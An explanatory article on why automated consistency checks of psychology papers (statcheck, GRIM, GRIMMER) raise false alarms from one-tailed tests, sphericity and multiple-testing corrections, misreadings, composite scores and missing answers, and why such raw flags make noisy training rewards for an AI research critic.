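# False alarms in automated consistency checks of research papers, and their effect as training rewards

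## What does an automated consistency check test, and what does a flag mean?

An automated consistency check is a program that tests whether the numbers in a research paper can all be true together. It doesn't need the study's data, because papers print numbers that constrain one another. A reader who has two of them can often work out the third, or at least rule out some values for it. The best-known checks come from psychology. *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015) introduced statcheck, which recomputes the p-values of significance tests. *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) showed how to find averages that no set of whole-number answers could produce. A flag means that the check found a set of numbers to be inconsistent under the program's assumptions.

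Nuijten's team ran statcheck on 30,717 articles from eight psychology journals and extracted 258,105 test results. The program flagged 9.7% of those results, and about half of the articles with readable results had at least one flag. A flagged paper may still have reached the right conclusions, because some flags have innocent explanations and others mark typos that change nothing important. A flag is therefore a noisy label for flawed research. The noise matters more when someone uses flags to train a research critic, an AI model that looks for flaws in papers, because the critic will learn to do whatever is rewarded.

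### Three numbers that must agree

Suppose a researcher gives one group of volunteers a drug and another a placebo, then compares their memory scores. The two averages will differ a little by chance even if the drug does nothing. A test statistic, such as t, F, z or χ² depending on the design, measures the difference relative to the scatter in the data. The degrees of freedom are roughly the number of independent pieces of information for estimating that scatter, which here grows with the number of participants. The p-value is the probability of a test statistic at least as extreme as the researcher's under a statistical model in which the drug has no effect. People often misread it as the probability that the drug has no effect. Psychologists conventionally call a result significant when p is below .05.

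The test statistic and its degrees of freedom fix the p-value. For a t-test that counts extreme results in both directions, which statisticians call a two-tailed test, the rule is

p = 2 × P(T ≥ |t|),

where T follows the t distribution with the given degrees of freedom. A paper that prints "t(30) = 1.96, p = .059" therefore gives the reader 30 degrees of freedom, a test statistic of 1.96, and a p-value that anyone can recompute from the other two.

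### How statcheck works

statcheck begins by converting the article, usually a PDF or HTML file, into plain text. This can go wrong before any statistics come into it. Some publishers insert signs such as "<" and "=" as images, which disappear in the conversion from PDF, and Nuijten's team restricted its survey to HTML files for that reason. Nuijten (2026), in *statcheck*, the manual for version 1.6.1, still recommends HTML over PDF.

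The program then searches the text for test results in the fixed format that the American Psychological Association (APA) prescribes, which consists of a letter for the test, the degrees of freedom in parentheses, the value, and the p-value. It recognises t, F, χ², z and Q tests as well as correlations. Even a small departure from the format can make statcheck miss a result. For example, it skips "F(2, 70) = 4.48, MSE = 6.61, p < .02" because the MSE comes between the F value and the p-value. It also usually misses results in tables. According to the FAQ of the statcheck web app, the program detects about 60% of the significance tests in typical psychology journals.

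Statcheck then recomputes the p-value. Because the 1.96 in the example is rounded, a single recomputed p-value would be too strict, so statcheck calculates a range. Pleunes (2025) works through the example in *Using AI-Powered Data Extraction to Improve Reproducibility in Scientific Literature*. The unrounded t could be anything from 1.955 up to just under 1.965. These limits give p = .05996 and p = .05873, so any p-value between them is compatible with the printed test statistic.

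The last step is to compare the reported p-value with the recomputed range. The reported .059 lies inside the range, so the result passes. statcheck would have flagged p = .062 as an inconsistency. It would have flagged p = .049 as a decision error (a "gross inconsistency" in the older papers), because that value is below the .05 threshold and every recomputed value is above it. The allowance for rounding often favours the paper. Nuijten and colleagues give the example of t(28) = 2.0, p < .05. A t of exactly 2.0 yields p = .055, which is not significant, but a t of 2.05, which also rounds to 2.0 when the software rounds down, yields .0498. statcheck therefore accepts the result.

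### GRIM and GRIMMER

GRIM stands for Granularity-Related Inconsistency of Means. Many psychological measures are whole numbers, such as a rating from 1 to 7 or a count of symptoms. If N people each give one whole-number answer, the total is also a whole number, so the mean must be a whole number divided by N. With ten people, the mean can be 3.4 or 3.5 but nothing in between.

Rounding complicates this slightly. A mean M that the authors round to D decimal places in the usual way stands for a true mean somewhere in the interval from M − 0.5 × 10⁻ᴰ up to, but not including, M + 0.5 × 10⁻ᴰ. Multiplying by N gives the interval in which the total must lie:

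[(M − 0.5 × 10⁻ᴰ) × N, (M + 0.5 × 10⁻ᴰ) × N).

The mean passes if the interval contains a whole number and fails otherwise. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, applies the formula to a mean of 56.47 on a symptom checklist with n = 10. The total would have to lie between 564.65 and 564.75, where there is no whole number, so the mean fails. A reader could spot this problem by eye, because the mean of ten whole numbers has at most one decimal place. The problem is harder to see in an example that Brown and Heathers made up for their paper, a reported mean of 5.19 for 28 people. A total of 145 gives 5.18 and 146 gives 5.21, so no total gives 5.19.

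The test catches fewer errors as samples grow. With two decimal places and a sample size N below 100, only about N of the 100 possible endings can occur, so a randomly mistyped mean has roughly an N in 100 chance of passing. Brown and Heathers calculate that with a sample of 75, a single wrong mean passes 75% of the time, but six wrong means all pass only 17.8% of the time. At 100 people or more, practically every two-decimal mean passes.

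*The GRIMMER test* (Anaya, 2016) extends the idea to standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely answers spread around their mean. According to *GRIMMER basics*, a guide to the scrutiny software that runs the test, a result passes GRIMMER if its mean passes GRIM and some set of whole numbers, with a total that GRIM allows, can produce the reported standard deviation.

GRIM's arithmetic is mechanical, but choosing its inputs is less so. statcheck finds its inputs together in one string of text, but for GRIM, someone has to match a mean with the right sample size and establish that the answers were whole numbers. Pleunes found this information scattered across the paper. He tried having a language model (GPT-4o-mini) collect it, but this produced few correct flags, partly because the model often could not determine whether GRIM applied to a given mean.

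### What a flag establishes

A flag means that the reported numbers and the program's assumptions cannot all be true. At least one number or assumption is wrong, but the arithmetic cannot show which.

Statcheck assumes, among other things, that the text was converted correctly, that the test was two-tailed, and that the p-value belongs to the test statistic and degrees of freedom beside it. A legitimate one-tailed test or a p-value that the authors corrected for multiple testing can violate these assumptions. GRIM assumes that each answer was a whole number, that the mean is a plain average of those answers, that N is the number of people who contributed to that mean, and that the rounding followed the usual rule. A composite score or a few missing answers can cause GRIM to flag a correct mean as impossible.

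Defenders and critics of these tools both accept that a flag depends on assumptions. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026), a paper on detecting fabricated tables, describes such checks as "powerful when their assumptions hold". The preprint on GRIM's misuses recommends stating the assumptions in any accusation, so readers know that a mean is inconsistent *if* the variable took whole-number values and the sample size is right. *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016), a reply to the paper that introduced statcheck, argues that the program is valid for only a subset of papers and that nobody should judge the quality or integrity of a paper's statistics on its output alone.

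Even when the assumptions hold, a flag does not show which number is wrong. Nuijten notes that statcheck implicitly treats the p-value as the error, although the error could just as well be in the test statistic or the degrees of freedom. Nuijten and colleagues give the example of an author who means to report F(2,56) = 12.03, p < .001 but types 1.203 instead of 12.03. The recomputed p-value is then about .31, so statcheck reports a decision error, even though the reported p-value and the claim of significance are both correct.

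Readers can take a flag to show any of three things, each stronger than the last. The weakest is that the numbers are inconsistent, given the check's assumptions, and a flag does establish this. The second is that the authors misreported something, which requires the assumptions to be true of this paper. The strongest is that a conclusion of the paper is unsafe. To establish that, someone must also find out which number is wrong and what depends on it. statcheck cannot help with this because, as its makers acknowledge, it does not distinguish a test of the paper's main hypothesis from a routine side check, such as whether participants noticed the experimental manipulation.

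How far up this ladder a flag gets decides which of three outcomes it has:

- A **benign discrepancy** disappears once the context is known. Nobody reported anything wrongly.
- A **slip** is a real reporting error that leaves the conclusion unchanged.
- A **material flaw** is a confirmed error that changes a conclusion a reader would rely on.

Brown and Heathers found examples of each when they tried GRIM on 260 psychology articles. Of the 71 articles with testable means, 36 appeared to contain at least one impossible mean. They requested data for the 21 articles that looked most worrying, and received data or enough detail to check nine. All nine contained at least one reporting error. Because these were the worst-looking cases, and their authors were willing to cooperate, this result does not show how often a flag is right in general.

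In one of the nine, part of the flag was benign because Brown and Heathers had misread the article. The measure was an average over several questions, so some of the apparently impossible means were correct. In another, the author had excluded several participants from the analysis but left them in the reported sample size. Brown and Heathers did not think this slip needed a correction. The case closest to a material flaw had impossible means and other misprinted statistics, and the data also revealed errors in the analysis, including follow-up tests that used the wrong means. Brown and Heathers thought there was a strong case for retracting that article. GRIM had led them to it, but could not have found the faulty follow-up tests by itself.

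A fourth article is hard to classify. A spreadsheet formula used to calculate most of two tables had selected the wrong cells, so there was definitely an error, but Brown and Heathers could not tell even from the data whether it affected the main results. Whether an error is a slip or a material flaw also depends somewhat on the reader. Nuijten and Polanin (2020), in *statcheck*, point out that a mistyped test statistic can enter a later meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, and distort its estimate. The same error could be harmless to someone who reads only the original paper's conclusion.

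The absence of a flag proves little either. As *Beyond fabrication* (2026) observes, these checks test whether numbers are consistent with one another, not whether they agree with outside evidence. An invented data set with correctly calculated statistics would therefore pass.

### Why flags look attractive as a training reward

Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, something scores it, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, the score can come from a program that compares the answer with a known solution or runs the code against tests. *PaperSearchQA* (2026) describes this method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as training in which the only signal is whether an automatic verifier accepts the model's final output. The reward is often 1 or 0, and no human has to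 grade the intermediate steps.

Criticism of research has no such verifier. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) argues that the method is hard to extend to scientific judgement, which has no ground truth to check against, and proposes learning from citations instead. *ReviewRL* (2025) trains a model to review papers and rewards it partly for matching human reviewers' numerical ratings and partly on the verdict of a second language model. These signals are substitutes for a verifier. Citations and ratings record what other researchers thought of a paper, but they do not show whether a particular number in it is wrong.

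Consistency checks seem to fill this gap. They can be run on a large scale without a human grader. The statcheck survey covered a quarter of a million results, a search that Nuijten's team calls infeasible by hand. The same file and settings yield the same flags each time, and each flag marks a specific place in the paper. A developer who wants a research critic to find errors could run statcheck over a large collection of articles and reward the critic for finding what statcheck found.

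This is the **raw flag reward**: a reward paid whenever the critic's claim matches a flag, with no further checking. Write fᵢ = 1 if the program flags result i and fᵢ = 0 if it does not. A critic that claims an error in result i then receives

rᵢ = fᵢ.

The developer would like to reward yᵢ, which equals 1 only if result i contains a real error or, more ambitiously, a material flaw. The raw flag reward uses f instead. If statcheck flags both results, a critic gets the same reward for objecting to a correct one-tailed test as for exposing a false claim about a paper's main finding.

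Automatic verifiers in other fields also make mistakes. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open-source language models, reports scientific training tasks in which the reference solution and the verifier derived the answer in the same faulty way, so the verifier rejected every correct answer. The developers added an independent check that put the expected answer back into the original problem. Using raw flags as rewards would tend to cause the opposite error, rewarding wrong claims. If the critic and the program both wrongly treat a test as two-tailed, their results match and the critic's wrong claim is rewarded.

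### Three error rates

How much damage this does depends on how often f and y differ. They differ when the program flags a sound result or misses a real error. Three rates describe the problem, and much of the disagreement about how trustworthy flags are comes from confusing them.

A 2017 validity study by the makers of statcheck compared the program's output with results that other researchers had checked by hand. Pleunes reproduces the counts. With its default settings, statcheck read 685 of the results. It flagged all 34 real inconsistencies among them, wrongly flagged 26 sound results, and correctly passed the other 625.

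| Rate | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | share of sound results that the program flags | 26 / (26 + 625) | 4.0% |
| False-negative rate | share of real errors that the program does not flag | 0 / (0 + 34) | 0% |
| Precision | share of flags that mark real errors | 34 / (34 + 26) | 56.7% |

The program was right about 96% of the sound results, and yet more than two in five of its flags were false alarms. There is no contradiction. Sound results outnumbered errors by 651 to 34, so a small percentage of the first group came to nearly as many flags as the whole of the second. If π is the share of results that contain a real error, α the false-positive rate and β the false-negative rate, then

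precision = π(1 − β) / [π(1 − β) + (1 − π)α].

In this sample π was about 5%. Keep the program exactly as it is and apply it to a literature in which only 1% of results contain errors, and precision falls to about 20%; at 10% it rises to about 74%. A precision figure from one set of papers therefore does not carry over to another, even if the two error rates do. (One minus the sum of those two rates is the Youden index, J, a quantity that matters in the theory of learning from noisy labels.)

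The zero in the table covers only the results that statcheck could read. The full reference set held 1,120 results, and the program never examined 435 of them, so any error among those would go unflagged. The count of 26 false alarms depends on what the people doing the checking accepted as correct reporting.

How many flags count as false alarms also depends on which errors a developer wants the critic to find. The table counts any reporting error as real, however trivial. Only 8 of the 60 flags marked a real decision error, and the counts don't show how many of those 8 affected a conclusion that anybody would rely on.

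## Which innocent explanations set off p-value checks?

Researchers often have good reasons to run a one-tailed test or correct a p-value, but either can cause statcheck to flag a result. The FAQ for the statcheck web app lists one-tailed tests, Bonferroni-corrected p-values and corrected degrees of freedom as cases in which an author may have "deliberately reported an inconsistent result". Other false alarms result from errors in reading the page.

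### One-tailed tests

A researcher who predicts in advance that a drug will raise memory scores can use a one-tailed test, which counts extreme results in that direction only. Because the t distribution is symmetric, the one-tailed p-value is half the two-tailed one when the effect is in the predicted direction.

Suppose a paper reports "t(18) = 2.09, p < .05". The two-tailed p-value is .051, and rounding doesn't explain the discrepancy, because even a t of 2.095 gives .0506. statcheck therefore flags a decision error. But if the test was one-tailed, the p-value is .026 and the reported "p < .05" is correct.

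With 18 degrees of freedom, any t from 1.74 to 2.10 is significant in a one-tailed test but not in a two-tailed one. Correct claims of significance in that range all look like decision errors. Larger values of t cause less serious flags. For example, t(18) = 2.40 has a one-tailed p-value of .014, but statcheck computes .027. Both are significant, so the program reports an ordinary inconsistency. It reports nothing if the paper gives only "p < .05".

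statcheck has a rule to prevent these false alarms. It searches the whole article for the words "one-tailed", "one-sided" and "directional". If it finds any of them, and a flagged result would be consistent as a one-tailed test, it passes the result. Nuijten and colleagues used this rule in their survey. In the web app it is an option that the user has to switch on, so the same paper can have different flags under different settings.

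The word can appear anywhere in the paper and need not describe the test being checked. An article may use a one-tailed test once, in a side analysis, and two-tailed tests everywhere else, or "directional" might describe a microphone in a hearing experiment. Suppose such an article reports "p < .05" for a two-tailed test with t(18) = 2.09, when the actual p-value is .051. statcheck would accept this false claim because half of .051 is below .05. Nuijten's team cites a survey in which about 20% of psychologists admitted to rounding p-values down.

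The rule also fails when the effect goes in the unpredicted direction. Suppose the researcher predicted higher scores with the drug, but the scores were lower, giving t(18) = −2.09. The one-tailed p-value is now the probability of a t of −2.09 or anything higher, which covers most of the distribution:

1 − p/2 = 1 − .051/2 = .974,

where p is the two-tailed value. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, notes that a directional test can have either p/2 or 1 − p/2, depending on the hypothesis. statcheck considers only .051 and its half, .026. It flags the correct .974 even if the authors write "one-tailed" in the same sentence. To clear the flag, someone has to find out which direction the authors predicted.

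Other authors run a one-tailed test without using any of the three keywords. If they describe their prediction and the test in other words, the flagged discrepancy is benign. If they never say the test was one-tailed, the p-value may still be correct, but readers can't tell, and the omission is itself a reporting fault.

The R version of statcheck also lets users treat every test as one-tailed. This option is too crude for most articles because it halves the p-value even for an F test that compares three groups, where there is no single direction to predict.

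### Corrections for repeated measurements

Researchers often measure the same people under several conditions, for instance by testing their memory after one hour, one day and one week. They then compare the conditions with a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which produces an F statistic. The usual p-value for this F relies on an assumption called sphericity, which means that the differences between each person's scores in two conditions have the same variance for every pair of conditions.

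Real data often break this assumption. For example, scores from neighbouring time points tend to resemble each other more than scores from distant ones. If the researcher ignores the problem, the F test produces too many false positives.

The two usual remedies are the Greenhouse-Geisser and Huynh-Feldt corrections. Both use the data to estimate a number called epsilon (ε), which equals 1 when sphericity holds and can fall as low as 1/(k − 1) when there are k conditions. They differ in how they estimate it. The researcher multiplies both degrees of freedom by ε and looks up the same F value in the resulting distribution:

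corrected p = P(F′ ≥ F), where F′ has ε × df₁ and ε × df₂ degrees of freedom.

The F statistic itself does not change. The p-value gets larger, unless F is so small that the result is nowhere near significance.

Schmidt discusses this problem in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm*. One of the results that statcheck flagged was F(3, 21) = 3.37, p = .053. These degrees of freedom fit a study in which eight people each went through four conditions, since 4 − 1 = 3 and 3 × (8 − 1) = 21. The p-value depends on ε as follows:

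| ε | Degrees of freedom | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 3 and 21 | .038 |
| 0.80 | 2.4 and 16.8 | .052 |
| 0.78 | 2.34 and 16.38 | .053 |
| 0.67 | 2 and 14 | .064 |
| 0.33 (the minimum) | 1 and 7 | .109 |

A correction factor ε of about 0.78 accounts for the reported p-value of .053. But statcheck uses only F = 3.37 with 3 and 21 degrees of freedom, so it calculates .038. Because .038 is significant and .053 is not, it counts the mismatch as a decision error, even though the correction made the paper's conclusion more cautious.

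A reader could also use the table to test the innocent explanation without knowing ε. With four conditions, a sphericity correction can only move this p-value to between .038 and .109, so a reported p-value of .02 or .20 would need a different explanation. A value inside the range is compatible with a correction but could still be a typo.

### Corrections for multiple testing

A researcher who tests 20 nonexistent effects at the .05 level should expect about one significant result by chance. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction. With m tests, the researcher can either divide the significance threshold by m or multiply each p-value by m and keep the threshold at .05. Both methods lead to the same decisions, but only the second changes the reported p-values.

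A result of t(30) = 2.75 has a two-tailed p-value of .010. If it is one of six comparisons, two authors can properly apply the same correction and both conclude that the result is not significant, yet statcheck flags only one of the reports. The first author divides .05 by 6 and reports that p = .010 is not significant at the resulting threshold of .0083. statcheck passes this because the p-value agrees with the test statistic. The second author multiplies .010 by 6 and reports p = .060, which statcheck flags as a decision error.

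Schmidt writes that statcheck is also likely to flag corrected p-values from post-hoc tests, which compare pairs of groups after an overall test.

Nuijten and colleagues knew about this limitation. They compared statcheck's output with another team's manual check of 49 articles and found that statcheck had missed 11 corrections for multiple testing that the other team had taken into account. They expected the effect on their survey to be small, because a text search found "Bonferroni" in only 96 of the 30,717 articles and the name Huynh-Feldt in only nine.

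In a later study, *The validity of the tool "statcheck" in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017), the makers of statcheck found that corrections for multiple testing or violated assumptions were more common than they had first thought. They also found many inconsistencies in results with sphericity corrections, but argued that corrections do not explain the high overall rate of flags in psychology.

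Each innocent explanation produces a different mismatch between the reported and recomputed p-values. If the test was one-tailed and the effect was in the predicted direction, the reported p-value is half the recomputed one. A Bonferroni correction makes it a whole-number multiple of the recomputed value, unless it was rounded or capped at 1. A sphericity correction usually makes it somewhat larger, and the study design limits how much. These patterns can suggest an explanation, but a typo can produce any of them.

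### Schmidt's two flagged papers

Schmidt shows how badly these causes can affect a single paper. He goes through statcheck's output for two papers that contain corrected results and sorts the flags into hits and false alarms:

| | Flags | Real errors | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One paper | 18 | 4 | 14 | 22% |
| The other paper | 17 | 1 | 16 | 6% |
| Together | 35 | 5 | 30 | 14% |

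Six out of seven flags were wrong, so precision was about 14%, compared with 57% in the validity study's hand-checked sample. Precision can therefore vary a lot between samples. Schmidt chose these papers to illustrate a problem, so we can't use them to estimate how often statcheck is wrong in psychology as a whole.

False alarms cluster within papers because researchers usually apply a correction throughout an analysis. If they correct every repeated-measures F test but print the original degrees of freedom, a check can flag each result. A paper with 14 false alarms may therefore have a single harmless cause behind most of them. If it also had four real problems, someone who judged it by its number of flags would count 18.

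But the papers did contain errors. In the four real errors in the paper with 18 flags, the reported p-value was lower than the recomputed one. Sphericity and Bonferroni corrections raise p-values near the significance threshold, so they can't explain a reported p-value that is too low. The direction of a mismatch can therefore rule out one kind of innocent explanation, though a low p-value might still come from a one-tailed test.

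### Misreadings and misprints

The program can also raise a flag because it misread the page, even when the authors did nothing unusual. Chi-squared tests are especially prone to this because text conversion may drop the Greek letter from their symbol, χ², and leave only "2".

One flagged example in Schmidt's list is a chi-squared result of 0.13 with one degree of freedom and p = .718, which appears in the output with a bare "2" in place of the symbol. That p-value is correct, so a program that recognised the test correctly would have passed it. The lost letter therefore can't be the whole explanation, and something else must have gone wrong in the reading or the comparison.

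statcheck copes with damaged chi-squared symbols by accepting many variants, and this creates errors of its own. Böschen, who developed a competing extraction program, fed it 52 made-up results, one for each upper- and lower-case letter of the alphabet, such as "A(12)=.3, p<.05". statcheck detected 46 of them and treated 43 as chi-squared tests, although none was labelled as one. When he put "^2" after each letter, it treated all 52 as chi-squared tests.

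Some of these strings resemble what researchers really write. One example is R², which measures how much of the variation in the data a statistical model explains. In Böschen's tests, statcheck read "R2(12)=.3, p<.05" as a chi-squared of 0.3 with 12 degrees of freedom. That result would have a p-value of almost exactly 1, so the program reported a decision error. The tests show that such misreadings can happen, but they don't measure how often they occur in published articles.

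An early version of statcheck mistook results labelled t2 or F2 for chi-squared tests. Researchers who use words or pictures as test items often analyse their data twice, once across participants and once across items, and use these labels for the item results. The survey data contained 173 such results, and the published percentages imply that statcheck flagged 149 of them, 118 as decision errors. Removing all 173 only lowered the overall share of flagged results from 9.67% to 9.62%. The bug affected few results but flagged most of those it affected, so a paper that reported many item analyses could collect a long list of serious-looking flags. Statcheck's developers fixed the bug in 2016, and in Böschen's tests the program skipped results labelled t2 and F2.

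Conversion faults that break the expected format, such as lost operators, tend to hide a result from the check, along with any real error in it. Some operators vanish because the publisher inserted them as images. In other files, "=" turns into the digit 5, so that "p = .34" becomes "p 5 .34", as Böschen describes. statcheck did not recognise his example of such a result. A fault can cause a false alarm if it leaves the format intact but changes the apparent test or one of its numbers.

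Misprints are different, because the published number really is wrong. Suppose the authors submit a manuscript that correctly reports "t(18) = 2.90, p = .010", and someone at the publisher accidentally changes 2.90 to 2.09. statcheck recomputes the p-value as .051 and flags a decision error, even though the authors did their analysis properly and their conclusion stands.

Comparing the program's extracted text with the published page separates these cases. If the page has the right number and the software misread it, the flag is a benign discrepancy. If the page has the wrong number, the paper contains a real reporting error, whoever introduced it. The error in the example above is a slip. The accepted manuscript or the authors' original output might show whether the authors or the publisher made the mistake. That matters for assigning blame, but a research critic that pointed out the wrong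 number would be correct either way.

### Can flags favour the worse paper?

Schmidt argues that statcheck can reverse the correct verdict, because it tends to flag papers that correct their p-values properly and to pass papers that leave out a necessary correction. Böschen similarly worries that once the program confirms an uncorrected result as consistent, nobody may look at that result critically again.

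The F test from Schmidt's paper is a good way to test the claim. Imagine three authors with the same data, which violate sphericity with an ε of 0.78:

| What the author does | What the author prints | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the violation | F(3, 21) = 3.37, p = .038 | Consistent |
| Corrects, but prints the original degrees of freedom | F(3, 21) = 3.37, p = .053 | Decision error |
| Corrects, and prints the corrected degrees of freedom | F(2.34, 16.38) = 3.37, p = .053 | Consistent |

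Schmidt is right about authors who make the correction but print the original degrees of freedom. They get the most serious kind of flag despite drawing the right conclusion, while an author who ignores the violation and claims an effect that the proper analysis doesn't support gets no flag. If a developer used raw flags as a reward, a research critic would earn credit for objecting to the better analysis and nothing for noticing the missing correction in the worse one.

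However, an author who does the same careful analysis but prints the corrected degrees of freedom also gets no flag. Whether a paper is flagged therefore depends on how its authors report a correction, as well as on whether they make one. The same is true of Bonferroni corrections, where multiplying the p-value triggers a flag but dividing the threshold does not.

It is also often unclear whether a correction was necessary. In the survey by Nuijten and colleagues, the median article with readable results had 11 results. If all 11 tests were independent and none of the effects existed, the chance of at least one false positive would be 43%. But the tests in a paper often address different questions, so this figure alone doesn't show that a correction was needed. *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections* (2024) warns against an unqualified push for corrections, because it can lead researchers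 to adjust their thresholds in ways that don't match the inferences they are making. When the need for a correction is in dispute, an uncorrected p-value that passes statcheck is not clearly a missed error.

Schmidt's argument is therefore convincing about what can happen to particular results, but less convincing about flags in general. His own examples included five real errors.

One reply to Schmidt draws on advice from the makers of statcheck, who tell authors who use a correction to report numbers that still agree with each other, and not to put uncorrected degrees of freedom next to a corrected p-value. On this view, "F(3, 21) = 3.37, p = .053" is unclear even if the analysis was correct. A reader who tries to verify the p-value will fail, just as statcheck does, so the flag marks something the authors should have written differently.

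However, some authorities recommend exactly that format. The Japanese research note *自由度を修正した際の論文での報告について* ("On reporting in papers when the degrees of freedom have been corrected", 2025) quotes a 2008 editorial in the *European Journal of Neuroscience* by Sarter and Fritschy, who recommended printing the uncorrected degrees of freedom with the corrected test value to preserve "the transparency of the statistical design". Readers can work out the number of conditions and participants from the original degrees of freedom, which is hard to do from corrected values such as 2.34 and 16.38. The note also cites a 2004 article in a Japanese psychophysiology journal that recommends reporting F with the original degrees of freedom, then the corrected p-value, then ε. But it also cites guidance from National University whose example uses corrected degrees of freedom, F(1.382, 21.813) = 25.21.

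Corrections are also part of normal good practice in some fields. FieldTrip's *Which methodological details should I report in an EEG/MEG manuscript?* is a checklist for studies that record the brain's electrical or magnetic activity. It includes correcting for violated assumptions, for example with the Greenhouse-Geisser or Huynh-Feldt correction, and adjusting for multiple comparisons. A researcher who follows both this checklist and the journal editorial could get a series of flags.

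The reply is fairest when the authors never mention the correction, because a reader then can't distinguish a corrected p-value from a typo. The omission is a real, if minor, reporting fault. The reply is much weaker when the authors print ε next to the result, since anyone can then multiply 3 and 21 by 0.78 and recover the reported .053. Many papers mention the correction only once, in the methods section, without giving ε for each test. The reader then knows why the p-value is higher than expected but can't verify it exactly. statcheck flags all of these papers in the same way because it does not use ε or the sentence in the methods section.

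## When is an "impossible" mean possible after all?

GRIM flags a mean when no whole-number total, divided by the sample size, would round to it. The arithmetic is so simple that a flag can look like proof of an error. But the mean may be correct if the person running the test has misunderstood how the authors calculated it. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* lists five assumptions that a user of GRIM has to make:

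- The data are whole numbers.
- The mean is a plain average of the raw scores.
- The sample size is the number of people behind that particular mean.
- The user knows how many decimal places the authors kept.
- The authors rounded in the usual way.

The made-up mean of 5.19 for 28 people from Brown and Heathers shows how much depends on these assumptions. In their story, 28 students drink water with Kool-Aid powder in it and then rate, from 1 to 7, how far they believe that pigs can fly. The mean is impossible if each student gave one whole-number answer, but some other ways of arriving at 5.19 are possible:

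| How the mean came about | Divisor | Where the total must lie | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 people each gave one answer | 28 | 145.18 to 145.46 | Fails |
| One of the 28 answers is missing | 27 | 139.995 to 140.265 | Passes (140/27) |
| Each person's score averages two questions | 56 | 290.36 to 290.92 | Fails |
| Each person's score averages three questions | 84 | 435.54 to 436.38 | Passes (436/84) |
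| Each person's score averages four questions | 112 | 580.72 to 581.84 | Passes (581/112) |

### Whole-number data

Suppose instead that 5.19 is the mean age of 28 children. It fails GRIM if the researchers recorded ages in completed years. If they calculated each age from a date of birth, the ages could add up to 145.3 years, and 145.3/28 rounds to 5.19.

Brown and Heathers include ages in whole years among the data that GRIM can test. The 2026 preprint warns that commenters on PubPeer, a website for discussing published papers, often assume that ages are in whole years. The preprint recommends treating a flag on a mean age as valid if the researchers used completed years and inconclusive if they used fractions. The same caution applies to length of pregnancy, duration of illness, and pain that patients mark on a continuous line. When a measure is continuous, a GRIM failure is uninformative.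 GRIM is also unsuitable for some quality-of-life scores, because researchers weight or transform the answers before averaging them.

Papers don't always make clear whether people answered in whole numbers, and Brown and Heathers sometimes had to guess. In one type of experiment, people could offer another player up to five dollars, and some of them might have offered $1.50. In another study, researchers asked people to stand 156 inches from a live tarantula and estimate the distance in inches. Brown and Heathers thought it unlikely that anyone had answered with a fraction of an inch, but acknowledged that they couldn't be sure without the data.

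### Averages of several questions

Psychologists often average the answers to several similar questions into one score, called a composite. If each person answers three questions with whole numbers, each score is a multiple of one third, such as 5.00, 5.33 or 5.67, and the mean for N people is a multiple of 1/(3N). In general, the mean of a composite of L questions from N people has the same granularity as the mean of a single question from N × L people, so the divisor for 28 people and three questions is 84.

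This applies only if the authors averaged each participant's answers. If they added them up, each score is a whole number and the sample size needs no adjustment. A GRIM user therefore has to find out how many questions there were and whether the authors averaged or added the answers.

Users can easily cause false alarms by overlooking that a score combines several questions. *GRIMMER*, a guide to the GRIMMER functions in the R package scrutiny, includes six made-up means from 40 people on a three-question scale. The functions default to one question, and with that setting they wrongly flag three of the six means.

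Brown and Heathers misread one of their nine articles in this way, even though each had examined it independently before they discussed their differences. They concluded that "careful reading is always necessary" when using the test.

Some means are impossible even for a composite. In another of their examples, 21 people answer three questions and the mean is 3.77. The divisor is 63, and no whole number divided by 63 rounds to 3.77. But the test quickly loses power as questions are added. With 28 people and four questions, the divisor is 112, which is too high for GRIM to rule out any two-decimal mean.

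### Missing answers and excluded participants

Suppose one of the 28 students leaves the question about pigs blank. Statistical software usually ignores the blank and divides the total by 27. The paper may still describe a group of 28, because 28 students took part. If the other 27 answers add to 140, the mean is 5.185, which the authors correctly report as 5.19.

Exclusions have a similar effect. Researchers often leave people out of an analysis, for example because they failed an attention check. If the researchers report the number recruited but calculate the mean from those they kept, GRIM will use the wrong divisor. An exclusion normally removes a person from every result, whereas a blank answer affects only one question, so if an exclusion explains the 5.19, the group's other means should also be possible with 27 people.

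Wrong sample sizes explained at least some of the "impossible" means in six of the nine articles that Brown and Heathers could check. In one article, the authors had excluded five more people from a group than they reported. In another, two means came from a different number of people than the rest of their column. In one study, a single participant's missing values explained all the flags. For another article, the authors had lost the final version of their data in "a number of computer crashes", but the flags disappeared once Brown and Heathers adjusted the sample sizes according to the authors' notes.

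In such cases, the mean can be right even though the sample size beside it is wrong or incomplete. The flag is benign if the authors disclosed the discrepancy, for example in a note under the table that one person did not answer. Otherwise, they misreported the number of people behind the mean. That error is often trivial, but Brown and Heathers could not tell how much the five unreported exclusions had affected the results, and the groups in that study were small to begin with.

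One of the researchers Brown and Heathers contacted also pointed out that a person may answer only some of the questions in a composite. Suppose someone skips one of three questions and the researchers average the other two answers. That person's score is a multiple of one half, while everyone else's is a multiple of one third. The sum of the scores can then be any multiple of one sixth within its range. With 28 people, this raises the divisor to 168, so GRIM can no longer rule out any two-decimal mean. Brown and Heathers replied that such missing answers had caused inconsistencies in only one of their cases.

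### Decimal places and rounding

A mean of 3.4 from 16 people passes GRIM if the authors rounded to one decimal place, because totals of 54 and 55 both give 3.4. If they instead rounded to two places and dropped the final zero, the mean is 3.40 and fails, because no whole-number total lies between 54.32 and 54.48. If the other numbers in the same table all have two decimal places and some end in zero, the authors probably did not drop a zero from this one.

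Software can also make it unclear how many decimal places a mean was reported to. R stores the number 3.40 as 3.4, so the R package scrutiny requires users to enter means as text. GRIM becomes too lenient if a user drops the zero, and too strict if a user adds one that the authors did not intend.

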